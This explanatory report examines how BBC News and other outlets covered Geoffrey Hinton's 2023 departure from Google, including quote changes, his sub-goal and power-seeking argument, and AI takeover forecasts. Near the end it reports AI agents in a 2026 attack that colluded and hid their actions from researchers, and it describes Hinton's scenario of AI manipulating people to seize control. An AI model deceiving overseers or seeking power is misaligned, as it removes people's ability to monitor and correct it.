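# BBC News coverage of Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023

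## Hinton's resignation and how the news came out

On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research underlies most of today's artificial intelligence, had left Google and wanted to speak about the dangers of AI. BBC News, the news service of Britain's public broadcaster, interviewed him the same day. Other outlets often repeated his statements from that interview that some of the dangers of AI chatbots were "quite scary" and that the chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people but "soon may be". Journalists often called Hinton, then 75, the "godfather of AI", and many headlines about his departure used the nickname.

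The BBC was following up an American newspaper's article on Hinton's resignation. Within hours, Hinton publicly disputed one of the points that article emphasized. His comments to the BBC are easier to judge alongside the article and the other events of that spring.

### Hinton and neural networks

Hinton, born in London in 1947, studied experimental psychology at Cambridge and began graduate work on AI at the University of Edinburgh in 1972. He worked on neural networks, which were then unfashionable. Three years earlier, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published *Perceptrons*, a book about an early neural network that led most of the field to conclude such devices were nonsense. "People thought I was just completely crazy to be working on neural nets," Hinton recalled in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*.

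A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections between simple units. The Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) compares ordinary software to a recipe, in which a programmer writes out the steps and the computer follows them. In a neural network, each unit holds a value and passes it to other units, and a stronger connection gives that value more influence on the unit receiving it. The connection strengths are stored as numbers called weights.

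To train a network to recognise cats, engineers feed it a photograph, compare its output with the right answer, and calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. They then adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeat this with the next photograph. The calculation works backwards from the output towards the input, using a method called backpropagation that Hinton helped develop in the 1980s. After training, what the network has learned is stored in its weights rather than in a line of code that describes a cat. Because weights are numbers, engineers can copy them exactly from one machine to another, and Hinton's worries in 2023 depended heavily on this ability to copy them.

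The neural networks of the 1980s were tiny. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield worked with a network of 30 units, which has 435 connections if every unit is linked to every other. The Nobel Prize's account compares this with today's large language models, which can have more than a trillion parameters.

Hinton's approach won the field over in 2012, when he and two graduate students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a neural network named after Krizhevsky that recognises the contents of photographs. Krizhevsky trained it on a single computer with two graphics cards. Hinton has said that Sutskever thought they should do it, Krizhevsky made it work, "and I got the Nobel Prize." AlexNet won that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in identifying objects in pictures, by a wide margin. Hsu's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025) credits it with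 starting the approach to AI that now prevails. Very few machine-learning researchers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards, according to the University of Toronto's *Neural network behind Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize to be preserved*.

The three men had formed a company, DNNresearch, which Google bought in March 2013. Prakash (2023) gives the price as $44 million in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, a report for the business magazine *Fortune*. Hinton kept his university post. The University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013) announced that he would divide his time between the university and Google, so the job he left in 2023 was a part-time one he had held for ten years.

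Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. When reporters covered his resignation in May 2023, he was famous within computing but much less so outside it. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics, shared with Hopfield, only in October 2024. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cited their "foundational discoveries and inventions" in *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024).

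### The spring of 2023

"Chatbot" here means a program that answers in text and runs on a large neural network trained on text. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people were soon using it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, added a chatbot to its search engine Bing early in 2023. Search was Google's core business, and Google responded with its own chatbot, Bard. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger network than the one behind the first ChatGPT.

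That same month, the Future of Life Institute (2023) published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules for outside auditors to check. The letter is dated 22 March but became public about a week later; Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates Bengio's signature to 29 March. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed, and the number of signatories eventually passed 31,000.

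Journalists often described the letter imprecisely. Prakash wrote that it asked for a ban on the development of advanced AI systems, although the text explicitly rules out a general halt to AI development. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* lists LeCun among the signatories, which is probably a mistake. LeCun says in the same article that he completely disagrees with the idea that machines will dominate people because they are smarter, and the Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that someone had maliciously added false names to the list before publication.

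Hinton did not sign the letter calling for a pause. He told CNN, the American news channel, that this was because the United States should not stop while other countries, including China, carried on. Yet he told the *Times* that companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it." These positions are hard to reconcile. If nobody yet understands whether they can control the systems, the second remark amounts to a call for a pause with no end date, which is more than the letter asked for. Perhaps he thought a halt would be right but that no one could enforce it across borders. Nobody seems to have pressed him on the point in the reports of that week.

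### What the *New York Times* published

Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*, interviewed Hinton at his home in Toronto in the last week of April. His article appeared on Monday 1 May under the headline "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead". It was a profile with quotations, and much of it was about Hinton's career.

Hinton's immediate concern was that false photos, videos and text would flood the internet until the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore." He also worried about jobs, saying that AI "takes away the drudge work" and "might take away more than that." Competition between companies troubled him too. In passages reproduced by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, Metz reports him as saying that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the year before, careful not to release anything harmful.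 Then Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, Google began racing to match it, and the two companies were now in a competition that he thought might be impossible to stop.

Hinton's longer-term concern was the threat to humanity itself. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* summarized his view that AI might one day get rid of people if it learned to read and write code without human intervention. He had thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but he no longer did. He still considered the new systems inferior to the brain in some respects, but said that in others, what went on inside them might be "actually a lot better".

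Other outlets focused on Hinton's regret. The *Times* had reported that he partly regretted his life's work, and the technology site *The Verge* and *Smithsonian Magazine* kept that qualification. *Fortune* dropped it in a headline saying that he regretted his life's work. In all three later reports, "regret" is the journalist's word. Hinton's own quoted words are milder. He consoles himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not.

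A worse error was attributing to Hinton a phrase that was probably never his. *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), from the German international broadcaster DW, reports that he told the *Times* that advances in AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity." The South China Morning Post's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton quits Google to warn the world* attributes the same words to him. But the phrase comes from the pause letter, which other people wrote in March and Hinton declined to sign, and Smithsonian Magazine correctly credits it to the letter. The error most likely began with the news agency AFP and spread through its copy, since the South China Morning Post was running an AFP report and DW names AFP as one of its two agency sources. The misattributed quotation reached readers on two continents within a day.

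### Hinton's correction

On the day the article came out, Hinton objected on Twitter that Metz had implied he left Google to criticise it. He wrote that he had actually left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and added that the company "has acted very responsibly."

The two versions differ only slightly. When the *Times* promoted the article on Twitter, it said Hinton had left so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, which is close to what he wrote himself. He was therefore disputing an implication rather than a stated fact. The implication most likely came from the passage about stewardship, where "until last year" suggests that Google had stopped being careful. Prakash left those words out of her summary of the passage, so her version praises Google without that time limit. Hinton soon softened his objection a little.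 When someone on Twitter called the *Times* "garbage", he defended its reporters, wrote "Maybe I over-reacted", and explained that he was "just correcting a nuance."

In March, while still working for Google, Hinton had told the American network CBS that Google would be more careful than Microsoft with its chatbots, but people could dismiss that as an employee's loyalty. He made this point to the BBC on 1 May, and TechPowerUp's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton Departs Google* (2023) quotes him as having "some good things" to say about Google that would be more credible if he did not work there. The same item mentions that, at 75, he thought it was time to retire. Headlines about a scientist quitting in fear left out that reason.

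In Google's response, its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, thanked Hinton for a decade of contributions and said the company remained committed to "a responsible approach to A.I."

### The order of events

Reports differ on when Hinton resigned. CNN wrote on 1 May that he had left "last week", Prakash wrote that he left in May, and Smithsonian Magazine wrote that he quit in the week of the announcement. CNN's version is the most plausible, because Hinton had confirmed his departure by then and because, according to Neowin, the *Times* reported that he had spoken with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, the week before. Hinton therefore probably resigned in the last days of April, and the news came out in May.

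The interviewer for The Spectator Australia's *'We may be history'* (2023) met Hinton ten minutes after the *Times* announced his departure. Hinton said he had been unable to sleep for months. TechPowerUp's item dated 1 May already includes his remarks to the BBC, so the BBC also spoke to him that day.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | CBS interview with Hinton, who still works at Google |
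| About 29 March | The pause letter becomes public |
| Last week of April | Metz interviews Hinton in Toronto; Hinton speaks to Pichai and probably leaves Google |
| 1 May | The *New York Times* publishes Metz's article; Hinton replies on Twitter; the BBC interviews him |
| By 2 May | BBC News publishes its article, and *Newshour*, a radio programme on the BBC World Service, covers the story |
| 2 May | CNN interview with Jake Tapper |
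| 5 May | Interview on *PBS NewsHour*, the evening news of American public television |
| 9 May | Interview on *Amanpour and Company*, a discussion programme that PBS also shows |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the Statement on AI Risk |

Hinton had spoken publicly about the danger of AI before he left Google, although a common reading of the story is that he kept silent until then. As the first line of the table shows, the American broadcaster CBS asked him five weeks before the *Times* article how likely it was that AI would wipe out humanity, and he answered that it was "not inconceivable". Few people outside the field seem to have noticed the interview, and his opinion became news when he resigned.

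At the end of the month, Hinton signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which is one sentence long. Its signatories hold that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement's subject is existential risk, which also includes any permanent loss of human control over the future, but the sentence names only extinction. Hinton is the first signatory listed. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies then building the strongest systems, also signed. No leader of Meta had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

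The statement did not call for a halt or any other specific measure, so Hinton's objection about China did not apply to it. This also meant that executives could sign it without slowing anything down. Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru said so, and complained that people who had invested billions in these companies were now promoting fears of what AI might do by itself. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this".

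## What Hinton told the BBC and how the wording changed

In his BBC interview, Hinton described the dangers of AI in general as "quite scary". Most readers probably thought he meant chatbots, because the BBC had reworded the sentence containing the quote by lunchtime in London on 2 May.

The earlier wording survives in a copy of the BBC report republished by RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster. Outlets that republish BBC reports sometimes cut or alter them. RNZ posted its copy, *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* (2023), at 14:07 local time on 2 May, just after three in the morning in London. It quotes Hinton as saying, "I can now just speak freely about what I think the dangers might be ..." Here "them" refers to the dangers, and neither sentence mentions chatbots. RNZ had no interview of its own, so the quotation must have come from the BBC.

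The word "quite" is slightly ambiguous, because it often means "fairly" in British English, while Americans tend to hear "very". Hinton grew up in England and has spent most of his career in North America, so he could have meant either.

The recordings do not establish the exact wording. The text of the BBC's page for its interview video includes the "speak freely" sentence and confirms that Hinton spoke on the Monday, but does not include "quite scary". The phrase is also missing from a transcript of a BBC News television report from 2 May, published on a Japanese page for learners of English, *【AIニュース】英語解説を日本語で読む* (2023). That report used only a few clips from the interview, so the absence is weak evidence. The evidence for the remark is therefore the BBC's written article, which kept "quite scary" in quotation marks through every later version.

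*AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits job* (Shirreff, 2023), in the *Independent*, shows which dangers Hinton had in mind by quoting parts of the BBC interview that the BBC's article omits. Hinton talked about spam bots and about authoritarian leaders manipulating their electorates. He then turned to "another particular thing", the existential risk "when these things get more intelligent than us". Spam and propaganda are dangers of chatbots in the ordinary sense, since a chatbot makes text easy to produce. The existential risk is much wider, and he took care to raise it separately.

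### The versions of the BBC article

The BBC revised its article several times. Most of the copies have no timestamp, but their order can be worked out from small differences in the text. The RNZ and Saudi Gazette copies both contain the error "would try use AI", which later versions correct. Citi Newsroom in Ghana and 21st Century Chronicle in Nigeria ran matching texts. Two newsrooms in different countries are unlikely to have made the same edits, so that wording was almost certainly the BBC's own. The longest version is on the BBC's site, under the title *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*.

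| Passage | RNZ | Saudi Gazette | Citi Newsroom | BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Speak freely" | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| What is "quite scary" | Some of "them", the dangers | Some dangers of AI chatbots | Some dangers of AI chatbots | Some dangers of AI chatbots |
| Chatbots "soon may be" more intelligent | After the remarks on GPT-4 | Straight after "quite scary" | Straight after "quite scary" | Straight after "quite scary" |
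| Putin example | Present | Absent | Present | Present |
| Comparison with 10,000 people sharing knowledge | Absent | Present | Present | Present |
| Hinton's age | One of "several other reasons" for leaving | One of "several other reasons" for leaving | Something he "accepted" had played a part | Something he "accepted" had played a part |
| Pause letter and China | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present |

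Changing "them" to "AI chatbots" altered the meaning somewhat. The new wording kept Hinton's "some" and put quotation marks only around the two words he had used, but it narrowed the subject from whatever dangers he wanted to discuss to those of chatbots, which were getting wide attention that spring.

Moving the sentence on intelligence was closer to ordinary editing. In the RNZ copy, Hinton says that GPT-4 knows far more than any person, reasons less well, and is improving fast, and he concludes, "So we need to worry about that." He ends by saying that such systems are not more intelligent than people "as far as I can tell" but "soon may be". The clips in the television report run in the same order, which suggests that he spoke in that order.

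The later article opens with the conclusion and gives the reasons several paragraphs down, as reporters routinely do with a strong quotation. As a result, a reader who sees "quite scary" and then "soon may be" will take the second as the explanation of the first. Hinton does not explicitly make that link in his recorded words, but the impression is fair because he did tell the BBC that machines more intelligent than people were an existential risk.

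All these versions contain the same mistake. The BBC paraphrased Hinton as saying that chatbots could "soon overtake" the amount of information in a human brain, but in the quotation directly below, he says that GPT-4 already "eclipses a person" in general knowledge "by a long way". His prediction about the near future concerned intelligence.

A few edits were trivial. In both Shirreff and the television transcript, Hinton explains how "these chats" can know so much, while the BBC's article has "these chatbots". He may have said "chats", and an editor changed it.

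Republishers also made cuts, so a sentence missing from a syndicated copy may have been in the BBC's article all along, as the Putin example shows. When the BBC asked Hinton what he meant by "bad actors", he offered a "nightmare scenario" in which someone like the Russian president gives robots the ability to create their own sub-goals. A sub-goal is an intermediate aim that a system adopts because it helps reach the goal it was given. Hinton's example was "I need to get more power".

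The sentence about Putin appears in the RNZ copy and the later ones, so the Saudi Gazette most likely removed it. The punctuation also suggests a cut. British papers leave a quotation open at the end of a paragraph when the speaker continues in the next, and the Saudi Gazette's text has an open quotation just before the gap. Without the sentence, its readers learned that "this" might create power-seeking sub-goals, but not that a person had first decided to allow it. In Tanzania, the Daily News' *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* stops after the remarks on GPT-4, so it omits the whole nightmare scenario and everything he said in Google's favour.

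### Repetition by other outlets

Outlets that wrote their own stories from the BBC's article usually started from the chatbot wording. For *Fortune* on the morning of 2 May, Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, applied "quite scary" to potential threats from "A.I. chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT". Taylor's opening sentence describes the nightmare scenario as one in which chatbots like ChatGPT "begin to seek power". Hinton had talked about robots, and about a human ruler who chooses to let them set their own sub-goals. Taylor does quote the Putin example further down, so a patient reader could correct the opening, but the headline also leaves the ruler out. (Taylor dates the BBC interview to Tuesday as well, a day late.)

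IBTimes UK's *The 'Godfather of AI' quits Google and warns us all* was the loosest retelling. It omits the word "dangers" and reports that Hinton "now finds" ChatGPT itself, or chatbots like it, quite scary. It quotes the words "nightmare scenario" without describing the scenario, before moving on to his remarks about digital intelligence. It also reports that he thought "to some small degree" that AI would bring more benefits than risks, whereas the BBC had reported that he expected "many more benefits than risks" in the shorter term. This nearly reverses the emphasis, and it matters more than the changes to "quite scary" because it makes Hinton seem barely optimistic about the next few years.

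American readers got the BBC's quotations through the Associated Press, a news agency that supplies newspapers across the country. The Christian Science Monitor was one of the papers that printed the agency's report. Its version, *Heed the warning signs?*, repeats the chatbot paraphrase and puts the sentence on intelligence straight after it, as the BBC's revised article does. Hinton declined to comment further to the agency that Tuesday, which may be why its reporters relied on interviews he had given to others. The summary under the headline is closer to what he said because it applies "quite scary" to dangers of "the same technology he helped build".

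Not every outlet narrowed the phrase to "AI chatbots". A picture caption in the Irish Business Post's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns of immediate danger* says he described the dangers of AI as quite scary. Silicon UK's *Godfather Of AI, Geoffrey Hinton, Quits Google* used the chatbot wording but followed it with his point that a system able to write lots of text automatically makes for very effective spambots, a danger that "AI chatbots" describes accurately.

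Hinton publicly objected to at least one headline from this period. CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, ran one saying that he believed AI could wipe out humans, followed by the sentence "In the meantime, there's money to be made". On Twitter he called the headline dishonest, because a journalist had said the second sentence and readers had no way to know that. The remark made him sound cynical about the danger he was warning of. His complaint was stronger than any that could be made about the BBC's paraphrase, because the BBC used quotation marks to separate his two words from its own, while CBC ran the two remarks together as though he had said both.

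### Regret and the "statement"

The second sentence of the BBC article condenses the *New York Times* article and gets two points slightly wrong. It says that Hinton announced his resignation "in a statement" to the newspaper, "saying he now regretted his work".

Hinton gave the *Times* an interview, not a statement. According to NY1's *Geoffrey Hinton, 'godfather of AI,' leaves Google to warn about technology's risks* (2023), it took place on the Thursday before, in anticipation of the announcement. The BBC's television report correctly called it "a lengthy interview", but the BBC's website got this wrong.

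The BBC also dropped the *Times*'s qualification that only "a part of him" regretted his life's work, which turned mixed feelings into a settled verdict. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* and Silicon UK kept the qualification. The word "statement" made the change worse because it suggests that Hinton drafted the wording and chose what to include, when the source was a reporter's paraphrase of a remark from a long conversation. IBTimes UK combined the two errors, writing that "in his announcement" Hinton "states that he now regrets his life's work".

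Hinton appeared on *60 Minutes*, the CBS current affairs programme, in October 2023, and the University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* made the opposite claim, that he had no regrets, given the technology's enormous potential benefits. This is also a paraphrase, and the university has some interest in its most famous professor being at peace with his work.

His later statements suggest that both accounts were too simple. CKPGToday's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reports that in December 2024 he said he had no "guilty regret", which he defined as the regret of someone who knew at the time that they were doing wrong, and that he would do the same again in the same circumstances. But he also thought his work "might have been unfortunate", because superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, was coming faster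 than he had expected. He wished he had thought about safety earlier.

A year after that he made the same distinction to Sun (2025), explaining that he had expected AI to be "mainly good" and had not been very aware of the risks. The phrase "a part of him" roughly conveys a wish that things had gone differently, without guilt. The distinction is compatible with what the *Times* published, but Hinton drew it long after May 2023 and may have sharpened it because reporters kept asking, so it cannot prove what he felt that week.

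### His reasons for leaving

The early copy includes all three reasons Hinton gave the BBC for leaving Google: his wish to speak freely, his age, and his belief that his praise of the company would be more credible if he didn't work there.

The revisions separated Hinton's reasons for leaving. After the BBC removed the "speak freely" sentence, the phrase "several other reasons" in the Saudi Gazette copy no longer followed a first reason. The BBC then rewrote that passage too. The final article says Hinton "accepted" that his age had played into the decision, which suggests an interviewer had pressed him, although he lists his age readily in the early copy. His praise of Google remains, but it now appears beside the company's response and reads as a defence of his old employer. His wish to speak freely is missing from the article's text but remains on the separate video page. Removing it from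 the article probably misled readers more than any of the BBC's other changes, since the article opens with danger and regret, which readers would naturally take as his motives.

Hinton wanted to say good things about Google. Lazarus, who interviewed him for *The Spectator* that month, quotes him as saying that the company had behaved responsibly "by not releasing chatbots", which it had possessed for quite a long time.

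He was less consistent about how far Google had restrained him. In a remark that the Associated Press repeated, he told *MIT Technology Review* that he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business, and that "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that." He put it more mildly a few days later in PBS's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, saying that he could express his views freely at Google, but that anyone who works for a company tends "to self-censor". The milder version fits the record better, since he had discussed the possible extinction of humanity on CBS in March while Google still employed him.

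Hinton's age may have mattered more than the coverage suggested. Google confirmed to the Associated Press that he had retired. In 2025 he told Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at 75 and was leaving anyway. This matches what he told the BBC on the day the news broke, which makes it less likely that he revised his motives in hindsight. If his account is right, he would have left Google at about that time even without his fears about AI, and retirement gave him the chance to talk about them.

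## What "more intelligent than us" meant, and how the claim has fared

Just before Hinton told the BBC that chatbots "soon may be" more intelligent than people, he compared the two on general knowledge and on reasoning, and reached opposite conclusions. His claim about intelligence rests on both comparisons and is easy to misread without them.

### Knowledge, reasoning and intelligence

Hinton thought GPT-4 already had more general knowledge than any single person. He was surely right, since no one person knows medicine, Portuguese tax law and the plots of minor Victorian novels. But this doesn't show that GPT-4 was more intelligent than people, because a large library also holds more facts than any person and isn't considered intelligent.

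Hinton ranked GPT-4 below people at reasoning, although he said it could already do "simple reasoning". He expected it to improve quite fast, and the only evidence he offered the BBC for this was the recent rate of progress.

Hinton did not define intelligence for the BBC, but his remarks suggest that "soon may be" was mostly a forecast about reasoning. If a network already knows more than people and falls short only in reasoning, better reasoning would put it ahead.

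In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* that spring, he called digital intelligence "comparable in intelligence now. Not as good, but getting there." He told PBS in the same week as the BBC interview that people would "probably" get things more intelligent than themselves "quite soon". "Probably" is stronger than "may", but two spoken answers are weak evidence that he had become more confident.

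In a short explainer at the end of its article, the BBC confused the claim by announcing "the rise of AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. The BBC described it as a system that can learn "a number of things within a remit", and gave ChatGPT as the example. By that definition AGI already existed, but Hinton had said a few paragraphs earlier that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people. Others define the term more strictly than usual. *‘Pipe Dreams’ … the future of work*, polymathmind's commentary on one of Hinton's later BBC interviews, defines AGI as AI that exceeds human intelligence rather than just matching it.

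### How copies of a network pool what they learn

Hinton told the BBC he had concluded that digital intelligence is "very different from the intelligence we have". His argument, with the unspoken steps filled in, goes like this:

1. Engineers can run many exact copies of the same network, because copying its weights copies everything it has learned.
2. The copies can learn from different material at the same time and then share what they have learned.
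3. People cannot do this. Every brain has its own wiring, so people pass on knowledge slowly, by talking, writing or demonstrating.
4. A digital network can therefore come to know far more than any one person.
5. A system that knows far more than any person, and reasons better every year, will at some point be more intelligent than people.

The sharing in step 2 is a routine part of training. Each copy works through its own portion of the text and calculates how its weights should change. The computers average those changes and apply the average to every copy, so the copies stay identical and each has in effect learned from all the text.

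Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns. If each of them read one book a week and no two chose the same book, after a year each would know the contents of 520,000 books, which would take a lone reader 10,000 years. Ordinary people could not keep up by talking, because at an hour per book, hearing about the other 9,999 books from a single week would take more than a year of nonstop listening.

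The comparison slightly overstates the machines' advantage. Sharing helps only when the copies learn different things, and "instantly" leaves out the time that computers need to exchange and combine their changes. The comparison could also mislead readers about how ChatGPT worked in 2023. Millions of people were talking to copies of the same network, but the pooling had happened in training, before release. The network's weights did not change during those conversations, so nothing one user told it immediately reached the others.

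In the PBS interview published by Bennett and Cuevas, Hinton estimated that a brain has about 100 trillion connections and runs on 30 watts, while a large network has about a trillion and uses something like a megawatt during training. He said that the network, with a hundredth of the connections, can still learn "much, much more than any one person knows". He took this to suggest that its learning algorithm is better than the brain's.

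That inference is weaker than the argument about copying. A network is trained on vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it may know more simply because it has had more to learn from. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of that text, which suggests that the brain learns more from each sentence. Perhaps networks store more knowledge per connection, while brains are better at learning from little experience. Hinton's figures are evidence only for the first.

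A network running on a megawatt uses as much power as about 33,000 brains. If it really does the learning of 10,000 people, though, it uses only about three times as much power as their brains, which would need 300 kilowatts in total. Engineers can also copy the result afterwards.

Step 5 has the least support, because Hinton relied on the trend to argue that a network's reasoning would overtake a person's. Pooling explains only why a network has so much knowledge, which was the part of the comparison he considered settled.

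### Why greater intelligence might be dangerous

A machine more intelligent than people would not necessarily harm them. Hinton's reason for expecting harm was a separate argument about sub-goals, which he explained more fully to PBS than to the BBC.

Someone might give an AI system a goal and let it choose its own sub-goals, the way a person who wants to get to the airport decides to find a taxi. Most sub-goals are that harmless, but some help with almost any goal. The most useful of these is to get more control, because "the more power you have, the easier it is to get things done". Hinton thought a capable system would notice this quite quickly. It would not need to hate people or have any ambition of its own, and he chose to leave sentience out of the argument.

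Superior intelligence matters at the next step, when the system tries to get the power. Hinton expected it to use persuasion. He compared people to a two-year-old who is asked to choose between peas and cauliflower and doesn't realise that it could refuse both. A system that had read Machiavelli and every novel ever written might manage adults the same way, and they "might not have a clue what's going on".

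The BBC article presented this argument through the example of Putin. Even if careful companies didn't let AI systems set their own sub-goals, someone reckless or hostile might. But the argument doesn't require a bad actor. Hinton told PBS that the worry arises when people give the system "a perfectly reasonable goal". Someone who read only the BBC article could easily conclude that Putin was the danger, and that keeping AI away from dictators would remove it.

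*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes Hinton as saying that "even if it's not a bad actor", an AI may derive sub-goals that make it want to get rid of people. He gave the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one would work out that the surest method is to eliminate people, while a "really smart" one would realise that whoever gave the order wanted a better world for people to live in.

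This complicates his earlier account, because here extra intelligence makes the system safer. Hinton answers that understanding what people want is different from caring about it, and that present systems mainly try "to achieve whatever goal you give them". He also thinks that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control, because that would be the way to get things done.

The main weakness of Hinton's claim in 2023 was its lack of examples. By September 2026 he could point to an attack that July on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, took part. According to Ma, people had told the agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw, but the agents also found ways to collaborate and, without being told to, to hide their actions from the researchers. This is good evidence that systems adopt troubling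 sub-goals while pursuing a task. It is weaker evidence that they would seek power in general, because deceiving the researchers served one particular task.

### Objections from LeCun, Mitchell and Domingos

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, disputes that knowing a great deal makes a system intelligent. He thinks a system must act on the physical world to understand it, which a chatbot trained on text cannot do. Hinton responded in an interview with Harry Lambert of the British magazine *New Statesman*, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* He said the requirement is "awfully tough on astrophysicists" because they can't act on black holes.

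The joke is good, but it is only a partial answer. Astrophysicists understand things they have never touched, so understanding cannot require acting on each object separately. But they spent their childhoods dropping, pushing and breaking things, and LeCun could reply that their ideas of mass and force began there. Hinton conceded that ChatGPT fails to understand some aspects of the world it describes. He attributed this to its narrow range of input, which engineers can widen, and said that understanding is just an updating of what a system knows, not a "magic internal essence".

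The science writer Philip Ball, also quoted by Marginal Revolution, was surprised by how simple Hinton's picture of the mind was, and wrote that cognitive scientists do not think about human cognition in this way. The blog's own question is more useful: why would a deep difference between AI and the human mind make dangerous AI hard to imagine? The sub-goal argument needs a system that is good at getting results. If a machine can plan and persuade, it hardly matters for safety whether it understands in LeCun's sense, so his objection weakens the phrase "more intelligent than us" more than it weakens the warning attached to it.

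On 3 May 2023 Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, suggested on Twitter that people should stop asking AI researchers when machines will become "smarter than people" and ask cognitive scientists, who know something about human intelligence. Hinton replied the next day, "I am a cognitive scientist." He had a fair claim to the title, with his degree in experimental psychology, and the BBC had called him a cognitive psychologist. But his credentials do not settle how to measure a machine against a person when the machine is far ahead in one respect and behind in another, and he had not given the BBC a way to do so.

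Also on 3 May, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wrote that most AI researchers think the idea of AI ending civilization is "baloney". Hinton answered that for a long time most people thought the earth was flat, and asked how Domingos would stop something much smarter than people from manipulating them into handing over control. Domingos cited no survey, and Hinton's comparison shows only that majorities can be wrong. Hinton's question was the better part of his reply, although he assumed that such a machine is coming, which LeCun and others deny.

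Hinton has since said, according to Fortune, that the chance of an AI takeover is very likely more than 1% and less than 99%, and that "pretty much all the experts can agree on that". The agreement is not as wide as he suggests, since LeCun, for one, has called the alleged threat "preposterously ridiculous".

### What he meant by "soon"

In the published BBC interview, Hinton did not say when AI might become more intelligent than people. When a Twitter user asked him for a date, he replied on 3 May that he now predicted "5 to 20 years but without much confidence". He added that he might be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking people, and that nobody really knows, "which is why we should worry now".

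Counting from 2023, that means between 2028 and 2043. Many people who read "soon may be" under a headline about a scientist quitting his job must have imagined an earlier date. It probably felt soon to Hinton, because until recently he had expected it to take 30 to 50 years or longer.

Hinton's record of predicting dates is mixed. In 2016 he predicted that AI would be reading all medical scans within five years, and he has since admitted to being off by "a factor of two or so, maybe even a factor of three". If his 2023 forecast of 5 to 20 years is too short by the same factor, the range becomes 10 to 60 years. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's predictions in October 2026. Hinton responded publicly and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

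### The later BBC interviews

Hinton returned to the BBC several times, and his forecasts there concerned different events. The table sets them beside two he made elsewhere.

| Date | Where | What he was predicting | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2023 | Twitter | Digital intelligence overtakes people | 5 to 20 years |
| May 2024 | *Newsnight*, BBC television | People have to confront an AI that is trying to take over | Even odds, in 5 to 20 years |
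| December 2024 | *Today*, BBC Radio 4 | AI causes human extinction | 10% to 20% within 30 years |
| January 2026 | *Newsnight* | Superintelligence arrives | About 10 years |
| Mid-2026 | A conference in New York | AI passes the best mathematicians | Within 10 years |

In the *Newsnight* interview of May 2024, Hinton said he was "very worried about AI taking lots of mundane jobs", as the technology site TechSpot reported, and that he had advised people in Downing Street that a universal basic income, a fixed payment to everyone, was a good idea. He thought AI would make the country richer, but that without government action the money would go to the rich and not to those who lost their jobs. He was most concerned about weapons that could decide by themselves to kill people. The year before, he had said that AI "may" become more intelligent than people, but polymathmind quotes him as now saying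 that it was "just a matter of when".

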